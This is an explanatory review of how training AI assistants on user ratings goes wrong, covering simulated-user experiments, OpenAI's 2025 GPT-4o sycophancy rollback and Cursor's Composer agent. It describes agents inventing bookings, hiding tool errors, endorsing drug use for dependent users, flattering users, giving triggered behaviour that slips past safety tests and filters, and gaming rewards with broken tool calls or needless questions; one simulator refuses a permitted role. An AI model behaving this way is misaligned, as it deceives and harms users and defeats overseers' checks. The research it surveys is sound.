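The mixture improved the agent's scores on standard safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. The likely reason is that the safety data reward good behaviour on the requests they contain, while the simulated ratings still reward harmful replies to people with harmful urges. An agent can do well on both by behaving differently in the two situations.

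#### Filtering the conversations

The second safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to check the conversations and keep harmful ones from counting as good examples. The researchers tried four versions. In one, they just asked the model whether the agent's replies were harmful, and in another they gave it a long list of principles. A third used a five-point scale and removed anything above 2, and the last used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid.

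Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering changed the kind of harm. One user wanted a pass for a film festival but worried that reading subtitles would be tiring. The original model mentioned a technical problem and offered to try again. After training on user ratings, the agent invented a weekend pass for $50. After training with the filter, it agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested watching a shorter film or a trailer before buying a pass.

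This happens because the proxy reward still differs from the true value after a filter is added. The agent now earns a high rating only if its reply also gets past the filter. A false confirmation is easy to catch, but a doubtful remark about subtitles looks like friendly advice. GPT-4o-mini often let such remarks through, even though its instructions stated that users could not see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deception.

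The filter failed differently in therapy talk and politics. It removed most of the bad examples, and the remaining conversations were much less harmful than the agent's usual output, but the agent still learned to behave harmfully. It apparently generalised from borderline replies that passed the filter to replies that the filter would have rejected.

GPT-4o-mini also did most of the judging in the final evaluation. If it missed subtle manipulation as a filter, it may have missed some as a judge too, so filtering may have left more harm than the researchers measured.

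### Why standard tests missed the change

Williams and colleagues ran their trained agents on three public tests, in all of which a higher score is worse. The first measures how much an agent's answers to quiz questions change when the user suggests an answer. The second checks whether the agent judges a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics differently when the user claims to like it or to have written it. In the third, the agent completes 400 unfinished sentences 25 times each, and the score is the share of sentences with at least one toxic completion.

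| Agent | Sycophantic answers | Sycophantic feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users exploitable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% exploitable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice on actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

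The booking agent had learned to invent reservations, but its scores were the same as before training. The advice agent's scores improved. The tests partly detected the change in the therapy agent when all its users were exploitable, since two of its three scores rose by about half. This increase disappeared when only 2% of users were exploitable.

None of the tests contains a failed booking or notes about a dependent user, so they miss the situations in which these agents behave badly. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Attackers usually plant backdoors, whereas this behaviour came from ordinary training on ratings.

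A developer could instead check the agent on conversations like those it was trained on. Judge models were good at detecting the open encouragement in the therapy and politics settings, but less reliable with the subtler replies in the other two. Outside testers would find this check harder because they do not have the developer's training conversations.

### Reasons that fit the reward

To see how training had changed the agent's written reasoning, the researchers also asked a therapy agent trained with 10% exploitable users to write out its goals and the reasons for them before replying. The agent had not written any reasoning during training.

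One simulated user was a restaurant owner who had gone three days without methamphetamine and feared losing his job. When the notes described him as open to examining the effects of his addiction, the agent reasoned about the dangers of relapse and suggested other ways to stay alert. When they described him as dependent on the chatbot, it reasoned that the drug was necessary for his job and that approving of it would keep him coming back.

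The agent almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Williams and colleagues tried to rule this out with notes stating that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took the drug. Only one of 20 replies advised him against it. In another reply, the agent reversed the facts and reasoned that he would die without it. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after the human habit of finding arguments for conclusions people already favour.

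If this happens more widely, developers can't rely on written reasoning to correct what an agent has learned from the reward. But the evidence consists of selected examples. The researchers also instructed the agent to keep asking itself why it had each goal, because its reasoning was otherwise vague, and they call this prompt very extreme. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply, so these passages do not show that the agent intended to manipulate anyone.

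### Was the result built in?

An obvious objection is that the researchers built the results into the experimental setup. In therapy conversations about overspending, for instance, they told the model playing an exploitable user that this person "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". An agent trained on that model's ratings will learn to approve of overspending. In the booking setting, the tool always failed, the simulated user disliked errors, and the researchers told the agent in its instructions that users would not know about an error unless it told them.

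Williams and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They call the advice setting unrealistic because users who took the harmful action always enjoyed it and then rated the agent more highly. They say they aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible situations, not to measure how often it does. Their main reply is that it may emerge even if only a small minority of users react as the simulated users did.

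That reply is reasonable for therapy talk. Some people surely reward a chatbot for approving a bad decision, and Sharma and colleagues found that real conversations that could leave users with false beliefs received thumbs-up at an above-average rate. The sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is a real case that somewhat resembles these results.

The researchers tested small minorities only in therapy talk, so the result is not evidence about the advice setting. The simulated minority was also unusually easy to learn from, because its members rated every reply and followed the same instruction, while real users seldom rate replies. All of the training conversations were about harmful urges. On a general assistant, 2% of the people with such urges would be a much smaller share of all users, and the developer would normally reward helpfulness and safety as well. Any of these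 differences could weaken the effect, but the experiment did not measure by how much.

The booking result doesn't depend on a particular minority of users, since any user who can't see the error may be pleased by a false confirmation. Real users would find out when no ticket arrived, but they might already have rated the conversation.

The instructions did not determine that safety training would fail within a few rounds, that the agent would tell users apart by their favourite colour, or that a filter would replace false confirmations with discouragement. These findings are the study's most useful because they concern how training responds to a bad reward, whatever its source.

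Williams and colleagues did not test their agents on real users, which they say would be costly and possibly unethical. They point instead to an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. The simulated experiments also provide little evidence about slow manipulation over many turns. When Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and the agent was not much more harmful than with one or two turns.

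### How closely simulated users match people

Developers now also use simulated users to train ordinary assistants, a much wider use than experiments on harm. They usually ask a strong language model to play the user, and two studies show how this can mislead the agent in opposite directions.

#### People who help more than the simulator

In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Salesforce built eight tasks in which an agent works with a simulated user, for example to plan a trip around the user's unstated preferences or to guess what the user is thinking of. A language model writes most of the user's messages, while fixed rules calculate the reward from progress on the task. The researchers trained small Qwen3 models with Qwen3-32B as the simulated user and tested them with GPT-4o in that role.

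The trained models did well with the new simulator, so they had not merely adapted to the old one. Training with GPT-4o as the simulated user generally gave even better results. But GPT-4o also simulated the user in the test, so part of that advantage may have come from training with the same simulator.

Qian and colleagues then replaced the simulator with real people in two of the tasks. In the guessing game, the smaller model's successes rose from 25 of 41 rounds to 32, and the larger model's from 23 to 32. People treated the game as a joint effort and gave hints, such as saying that an event was in the past "but not that far", whereas GPT-4o typically answered "yes", "no" or "maybe".

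This resulted partly from the design. In the other task, a story puzzle, the instructions allowed the simulator only those three answers to the agent's questions. Strict rules make a test fair and repeatable, but they exclude some real user behaviour. Qian and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between rigour and flexibility.

One of the eight tasks also shows how easily the reward can be misspecified in an experiment with a simulated user. The agent earns points for moving the user from strong agreement with a controversial statement towards strong disagreement. The score depends only on how far the user's opinion shifts, regardless of whether the agent's arguments are honest or the statement is false.

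#### People who help less

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite error in customer-service tasks. An agent based on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6% of the tasks with real users, but between 82.4% and 84.4% when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user, so it failed less than half as often with the simulators. Training with them would give the agent little practice with many of the difficulties that real users cause.

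The researchers attribute this to the simulators' own training as assistants, which makes them cooperative and explicit. Real users leave things out, change their minds and ignore questions. Less polished models did not solve the problem. Two small, unmodified Qwen models made the tasks too hard, and the agent's success rate was about 15 points lower than with real users.

MIMESIS is a user simulator built to behave more like a real user. Phan and colleagues first trained it to predict users' next messages in millions of real conversations. They then used 2,155 conversations in which people also reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to teach it 13 awkward habits found in those reports, such as judging an answer by a standard the user never mentioned.

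The larger, 9-billion-parameter version matched the results with real users much better. The researchers grouped the tasks by difficulty and compared the agent's success rates with simulated and real users in each group. The average gap was about 7 percentage points for MIMESIS and about 19 for GPT-5.5.

But MIMESIS is still easy to recognise as a simulation. A judge asked to tell real conversations from simulated ones was right about 89% of the time with MIMESIS, compared with 92% with Claude Opus 5 and 99% with GPT-5.5; guessing would give 50%. MIMESIS can also overdo a trait. In one recorded case, a customer who disliked sharing personal details asked why the shop needed them before giving them. Playing the same customer, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 gave the details at once, while the larger MIMESIS model kept refusing and finally asked for a transfer.

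#### What the errors do to training

Agents trained with MIMESIS as the simulated user averaged 29.5 on the UserRL tasks, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5. They also did better when each of nine other simulators played the user. This shows that they had learned more than how to deal with MIMESIS, but all nine simulators were language models and may behave alike in ways that people do not. Such behavior can misdirect training. For example, Wang and colleagues' document-editing agent got worse when its simulated user accepted poor edits.

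Safety training can also distort a simulator. Claude Opus 5 refused to play the user in the persuasion task, so every agent tested with it scored zero, no matter how good the agent's arguments were. Researchers who want to simulate vulnerable or malicious users may face the same problem.

A simulator can also notice more mistakes than a real user would. In one conversation that Phan and colleagues describe, an assistant told someone learning English that it had added missing commas when it had not, and the real user thanked it. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, playing the same user, all pointed out mistakes in the explanation, whereas MIMESIS accepted it. This is a single example, but it shows that an agent trained on real reactions might be rewarded for mistakes that an observant simulator would teach it to avoid. A more realistic simulator is better for studying that danger,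 but an agent trained to please it would have the same bad incentive.

The most important question for experiments like those of Williams and colleagues is whether simulated users give the same ratings as real ones. Phan and colleagues mostly measured how users write, what information they give and whether the agent completes the task. One of the benchmarks they used originally compared how simulated and real users evaluated the agent afterwards, but they had to leave out this comparison because they lacked the necessary survey answers from real users.

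## What companies have reported from deployed systems

Simulated users reward bad advice because researchers instruct them to. Companies that train on real users' reactions have run into similar problems, and OpenAI and the coding company Cursor have published accounts of theirs. These cases show that such failures also happen outside the laboratory, in products people use every day. They are weaker evidence about causes, because nobody set up a control group in advance and the companies chose what to disclose.

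### ChatGPT's update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI finished the release the next day, and users soon complained of absurd flattery. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a more worrying reply, to a user who reported having stopped their medication and hearing radio signals through the walls: "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

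OpenAI's fullest account is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. It acknowledges that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, as well as flattering them. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

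OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models in the usual order, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The reward combines many signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. To make an update, its engineers often test many small changes separately and then combine them in a single model.

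The changes in OpenAI's April update included ones to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favour agreeable replies and so probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

Changes that look harmless separately can do harm together. As a hypothetical example, suppose the combined reward scores an honest reply 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and three changes each reduce this lead by 0.08. Any one change leaves a lead of 0.12, and any two leave 0.04. With all three, the flattering reply scores 0.04 higher. Under the formula for the ideal policy, with β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the honest reply against the flattering one by 7.4 before the changes, 3.3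 after any one and 0.67 after all three. Engineers who tested each change separately would see a somewhat warmer model each time and have no reason to expect the reversal.

### Why the tests passed it

OpenAI ran automated tests on fixed prompts, covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Its safety tests mostly concerned malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. Internal experts also talked to the model, and a small share of users tried it in an A/B test. The automated results generally looked good and the A/B test suggested that users liked the new version, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some of the experts reported that the model felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI released it.

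The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were now also part of the training reward. A good result could show that training had worked, but not that the reward was a good one. When Meta trained its assistant on hearts, a separate helpfulness score fell, which alerted its engineers. OpenAI's release tests included no comparable score for sycophancy.

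Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, describe how the company chose this version. Engineers produced many candidates, kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety, and tested those with users. The winner was known internally as HH. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user.

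Return visits therefore influenced which version users got, even if they were never part of the reward. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, reports that people who train model behaviour at leading laboratories do not think about retention at all. Both accounts can be true, since one group may train the models while another chooses between the finished versions. Choosing the best of a few versions is a mild form of optimisation, like best-of-N sampling applied to whole models instead of replies. But OpenAI makes this choice at every update, and each new version usually starts from what the company learned with the last, so the effect may accumulate.

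The two accounts differ on how specific the internal warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, better measurement alone might not have prevented the release, because staff had already identified the problem and the company gave more weight to the figures.

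Test users liked a model that the public ridiculed within two days, perhaps partly because each test user saw only their own conversations, where praise can seem deserved. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, describes asking for feedback on an outline and being told that the material was "a game-changer". Goldman enjoyed the compliments at first, but then began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever call an idea second-rate. Once everyone had the update, people could compare screenshots and see the model praising almost anything. The online complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, so they don't prove that most users disliked HH.

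OpenAI wrote that people had also come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work. This is ordinary distribution shift, caused by users rather than by training. It made the flawed reward more dangerous because flattery does more harm in a conversation about stopping medication than in one about a spreadsheet.

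### How much the new reward caused

OpenAI added a reward based on users' ratings, and the updated model was more sycophantic. Both facts are well established, but how much the reward contributed to the sycophancy is an inference. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote only that each of several changes may have played a part. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked.

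Lambert suggests that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the policy then over-optimised against it. Such a model would have to learn from ratings of single replies instead of the usual comparisons between two. Lambert also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspects that sycophancy results when the person who writes a prompt also judges the reply. Both suggestions fit the theory and the experiments with simulated users, but OpenAI's account does not describe the reward in enough detail to confirm them.

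The sycophancy may instead have come from the system prompt. Goldman reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt before and after the rollback. The first version included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe". The second included instructions to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Georgetown Law cites Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who wrote that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI also suspected that the chatbot's memory of its users contributed, because it seemed to make sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a general effect.

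Comparing ChatGPT before and after the update can't separate these causes, because OpenAI changed both the model and the prompt in the update, then changed both again within about two days of noticing the problem. To separate them, OpenAI could test the old and new models with each of the two prompts, then retrain the new model without the thumbs reward and see how much of the flattery remained. OpenAI has not reported any such test in its published accounts of the incident.

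#### The version that OpenAI restored

OpenAI replaced HH with a version from late March, called GG internally, which was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering and annoying, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. The company did not return to a version before GG because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

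If the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't explain flattery that was already present in March, but users' preferences may still have been responsible in another form. According to *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by To Vima, OpenAI's researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices. OpenAI also wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models generally. Perhaps only the form or weight of this signal was new. The evidence fits a gradual rise in sycophancy over at least two updates, which became too obvious to ignore with HH.

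GG, or something close to it, probably mattered more to users than HH, because HH was fully available for only about three days. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases in 2025 of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. We can't tell from these cases how many of the crises ChatGPT caused, since some people among its hundreds of millions of users would have had one anyway. A victim-support group told the Wall Street Journal that most of the 300 cases of delusion it had compiled involved GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was the default model for most of that time, so it would probably appear in most cases even if it was no worse than other models.

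#### A better investigation of a sillier problem

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) provided much stronger evidence about a different reward. It investigates why OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins so often in their metaphors. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's replies 175% more often. Users could choose a personality called Nerdy, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its uses of the word, making "goblin" about 78 times as common per reply there as elsewhere.

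OpenAI then compared replies that the model had produced for the same task during training, some of which mentioned goblins or gremlins. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the replies with these creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Over the course of training, mentions of goblins increased in nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, although only replies written with the instructions earned this reward. The company concluded that the habit had spread from those replies to the ones written without the instructions, probably in part because it reused the model's own replies as examples for later training.

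The case shows that a developer can check what a reward favours, but it is not evidence about thumbs-up ratings, because this reward did not come from users' reactions. OpenAI could check the thumbs reward in the same way, by scoring pairs of replies to the same message, one flattering and one plain. A habit can also outlast the reward that produced it. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than its predecessor because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. Flattery could pass from one version to the next in the same way, which is another reason that restoring the previous version might not have been enough.

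### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when the A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to experts' impressions, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates. It had already promised to revise how it uses feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

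OpenAI reported in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It did not describe the change or give the weight of any signal, so it is hard to tell how far the change went. Its later statements about GPT-5 and the goblins don't give a weight for thumbs-up ratings either. Georgetown Law complained in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its corrections and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them.

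OpenAI directly penalized sycophancy when training GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy in conversations like those on ChatGPT and used the score as part of the reward. On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, the share of sycophantic replies fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones.

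These are large improvements, and the live figures come from a randomised comparison. But a sycophancy score is also a proxy. If the grader that supplied the reward also judged the results, the model could have improved its score partly by flattering users in ways that the grader does not detect. The system card does not state whether the two graders were separate. In an outside comparison of the two models in October 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better at the related task of detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

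OpenAI still uses signals from users. GPT-5 launched with a router, a component that decides which of several models should answer a message. OpenAI trains it continuously on when users switch models, which replies they prefer and how often the answers are correct. The company also still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. It says that returning shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. HH is a difficult case for this reasoning, since daily return was one of the measures on which it won.

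Commercial pressure has also continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt that they had lost a friend, so OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT had told staff the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and had linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then about 0.1% of users chose it each day, and some of them credited it with saving their lives.

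The protests resemble the earlier example in which people come to want the amount of praise they are used to. They could also have come from people who had always preferred a warm chatbot and chose GPT-4o for that reason. Nobody measured these users' preferences before they started talking to GPT-4o, so the two explanations can't be told apart.

### Cursor's coding agent

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, first trained on live users' reactions with Tab, a small, fast model that suggests the next piece of code as a programmer types. Jackson and colleagues call this training highly effective but give no figures. In March 2026 they described applying a similar method to Composer, the company's coding agent, which can read and edit a user's files and run commands. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version about every five hours.

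Most of Composer's training takes place in simulated coding environments. A computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person directing the agent is not, and Jackson and colleagues want to avoid the errors a simulated user would introduce. Agents can also learn habits that work only in the simulation. Federico Cassano, who led the research on the second version of Composer, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell its environment is artificial, and then raises its reward with tricks it doesn't use with customers.

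Real users won't use a bad agent, so Composer has to be good before live training can start. During live training, any strange behaviour it tries reaches a paying customer. The rewards are also noisier because each user request gets only one attempt, whereas in simulation the agent can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and training can compare each attempt with the average of the others.

For example, suppose half of users' requests are easy and satisfy the user 90% of the time, while the other half are hard and satisfy the user 10% of the time. If a satisfied user counts as 1 and a dissatisfied one as 0, the reward has a variance of 0.25. Differences between easy and hard requests account for 0.16 of this, and only the remaining 0.09 reflects how well a particular attempt went. Training can subtract the effect of difficulty when it has many attempts at each request, but mostly can't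 when it has only one, which helps explain why Cursor needs billions of tokens for each update.

#### What the A/B test found

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test among people who let the editor choose the model for them.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Time taken to respond | −10.3% |

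The changes are small but all in the intended direction. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error, sample sizes or starting values, but chance is unlikely to explain the rise in lasting edits. If 80% of edits lasted before and the increase is relative, about 4,000 independent edits per version would be enough to detect it, and Cursor's users produce far more.

It is harder to tell what improved. Response time fell by much more than the other two measures changed, so people may complain less simply because they wait less. Those two measures are also close to what training rewards, so they miss the same problems that the reward misses. Edits that users keep are probably better than edits they delete, but users will also keep an edit with a hidden security flaw until someone finds the flaw.

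### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking in Composer's training. In both, the agent learned to respond to hard tasks in a way that could not earn a negative reward.

#### Broken tool calls

Composer reads files and runs commands by making tool calls, which are short instructions in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

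Suppose a satisfied user produces a reward of +1 and a dissatisfied user −1. An honest attempt at a task with a 30% chance of success then receives −0.4 on average. Training therefore kept lowering the probability of honest attempts at such tasks, but it never discouraged broken tool calls, because Cursor's rule removed them from the data. Since the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1, lowering the probability of honest attempts raised the probability of other responses, including broken calls.

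The fix was to keep the broken calls in the data and count them as failures. A similar problem arises when unhappy users leave without rating anything. In both cases, the developer's records omit a bad outcome, and training shifts the agent towards that kind of outcome.

#### Questions instead of edits

In the other, subtler hack, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not be penalized for code it didn't write.

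Cursor wants the agent to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, so at first the change might have looked like an improvement. With the same invented rewards, a question earns 0, which is better than an edit with less than a 50% chance of success. Asking is reasonable if the request is unclear, but if the request is clear and difficult, the user has to answer a needless question and still has no code. A better reward would penalise needless questions, so that asking more would eventually stop increasing the reward. Jackson and colleagues report that a quirk in their reward function meant the incentive never reversed, and that the rate of editing would have fallen precipitously if they had left it alone. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate, but they don't explain the quirk or the new rule.

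This hack could also have made one of Cursor's A/B measures look better. Suppose an agent handles 80 easy requests, where 90% of its edits last, and 20 risky ones, where 40% last. In total, 80 of its 100 edits last. If it asks a question instead of making an edit for half of the risky requests, 76 of its 90 edits last. The share rises from 80% to 84%, even though users get fewer working edits. There is no sign that this explains the published figure of 2.28%, but it shows why a developer should track how often the agent makes edits as well as how many of them last.

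Both failures were cases of objective misspecification. Distribution shift was not the cause, because Cursor's data came from the current agent and its current users. Collecting fresher data under the same rules would have reinforced both habits.

### Do live users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives an agent more opportunities for reward hacking, since it can exploit every step from recording a user's behaviour to calculating the reward. But they argue that it also makes hacking harder to get away with. An agent that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, and there is no other sign that anything is wrong, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will not put up with cheating. They see each attempted hack as, in effect, a bug report that engineers can use to improve the training.

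Part of the argument is true by definition. As Jackson and colleagues point out, if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the agent better for them. Reward hacking happens when the reward doesn't capture what users want, so the argument depends on someone noticing the mismatch.

Cursor's own cases only partly support this claim. Its engineers discovered the needless questions because they were monitoring how often Composer made edits. Jackson and colleagues don't mention user complaints or describe how they found the broken tool calls. Any dissatisfaction from the broken calls could not have affected the reward, because Cursor was discarding those examples. A hack became a bug report because an engineer was monitoring something other than the reward. Live use makes this easier because it provides many other things to monitor.

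The GPT-4o update is a harder test because users liked the flattering version and came back to it more often, so further training on their reactions would have reinforced the flattery. Even so, within two days of the full release, users' complaints on social media had exposed the problem and helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw HH, which had passed the company's automated tests. As at Cursor, the useful evidence came from outside the reward. Public reaction was much less effective against GG, which OpenAI made the default again although it too was sycophantic, to a lesser degree.

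If a developer corrects only the faults users notice, the agent may end up with faults that are harder to notice. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Goldman that trying to teach a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it not to be sycophantic "when it'll be obvious". Williams and colleagues found something similar with simulated users. Their filter caught false booking confirmations, but the agent still hid errors in subtler ways.

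Cursor's argument is therefore most convincing when users can check the result soon. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and a programmer can run the code to see whether it works, but it can take months to learn whether personal advice was good. Code changes can also have delayed effects, such as making software harder to maintain.

Rapid releases make delayed effects harder to trace. Cursor could release 100 versions in three weeks at a rate of one every five hours. If a harmful behavior took that long to affect users, engineers would have to work out which version had introduced it, and most users would have used many of them. A company could keep a randomly chosen group of users on an old version for comparison, but Jackson and colleagues don't report doing so.

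They expect feedback to change as agents take on longer jobs. Users may check in only every few hours, so there will be fewer reactions, but each will concern a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. That should make the reward more accurate wherever the user can judge the finished work. But users will also see less of how the agent got there, and Lang and colleagues expect training under that condition to favour agents that make their work look better than it is. Cassano adds that a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down at the end of a long task doesn't show which steps deserved it.

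## Tests of remedies

Developers can limit the harm from a flawed reward with a KL or χ² penalty, a smaller weight on users' reactions, safety data, filters or stricter launch rules. They can also try to improve the feedback or the model that turns it into a reward. Researchers have tested several such remedies on recorded conversations, simulated users and paid participants, but they did not release the retrained agent to its ordinary users in any of these tests.

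### Learning from what users write

A thumbs-down shows that a user disliked a reply, but not which part was wrong. The user's next message often shows which part, so training on its content could correct that mistake without discouraging the rest of the reply.

#### Self-distillation from follow-ups

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the model's own understanding of the user's message to find the words at fault. They call this self-distillation, because the model learns from its own predictions when it has more information. In the earlier exchange about whether water is wet, the agent answered "YES, water is wet" and the user complained, "I said YES or NO only." Training on it has four steps:

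1. The system computes the probability that the model gives each word and punctuation mark of the reply after the original question.
2. It adds the complaint to the prompt, with a note that this is a future message from the user and should guide the answer.
3. It computes the probabilities of the same words again, without generating a new reply.
4. It trains the model, without the complaint in view, to make words more likely if the complaint raised their probability and less likely if it lowered it.

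The size of each change depends on

A = log π(word | x, o, earlier words) − log π(word | x, earlier words),

where o is the user's next message.

Suppose the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 0.60 to 0.66 and lowers the probability of the comma after it from 0.40 to 0.02. A is then about +0.1 for "YES" and −3.0 for the comma. Training barely changes the probability of the correct answer but makes the agent much more likely to stop after it. A thumbs-down on the whole reply would have discouraged the "YES" too.

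The researchers trained four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 14,000 WildChat conversations that others had selected because they contained feedback. To see how much the selection mattered, they also trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations chosen at random. The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores on standard tests. Other language models judged the replies for AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

| Test | Before training | After, selected chats | After, random chats |
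|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains from the selected chats are small but consistent. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved much more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but its score for maths and coding fell from 9.0 to 7.8. When the researchers trained this model to imitate the replies in the same conversations, its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9, so the improvement did not come from copying GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

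Kleine Buening and colleagues describe the method as robust to noisy and irrelevant messages. In one test of this, the random conversations reduced the gains but did not cause a large loss. The researchers also examined 24 example exchanges. In one, a user asked for an email and then for 27 × 4, and A stayed close to zero throughout the email. Neither test involved people deliberately teaching the agent bad habits. The researchers acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish a helpful correction from a hostile one, and suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the user's message.

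A sincere correction can also train the model badly. If the user with the business plan replies "I was hoping for more encouragement", training will probably make the words that point out the plan's weaknesses less likely. The paper's theory has the same limitation. Under idealised assumptions, the average of A over a whole reply equals the reward that the user's messages express, minus a normalising term. So at best the method maximises what users ask for, which may differ from the true value v. Even under these assumptions, a reply with a higher average A may not have a higher expressed reward, because the normalising term depends on the reply.

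Tests with simulated users suggest that an agent can adapt quickly to one person's wishes. When a simulated user wanted short, casual answers, a model judge preferred the trained agent's replies to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges. The judge was told to ignore factual accuracy. Another simulated user disliked opening praise such as "Good question", and the agent learned to leave it out. It could presumably learn to add praise for a user who enjoyed it.

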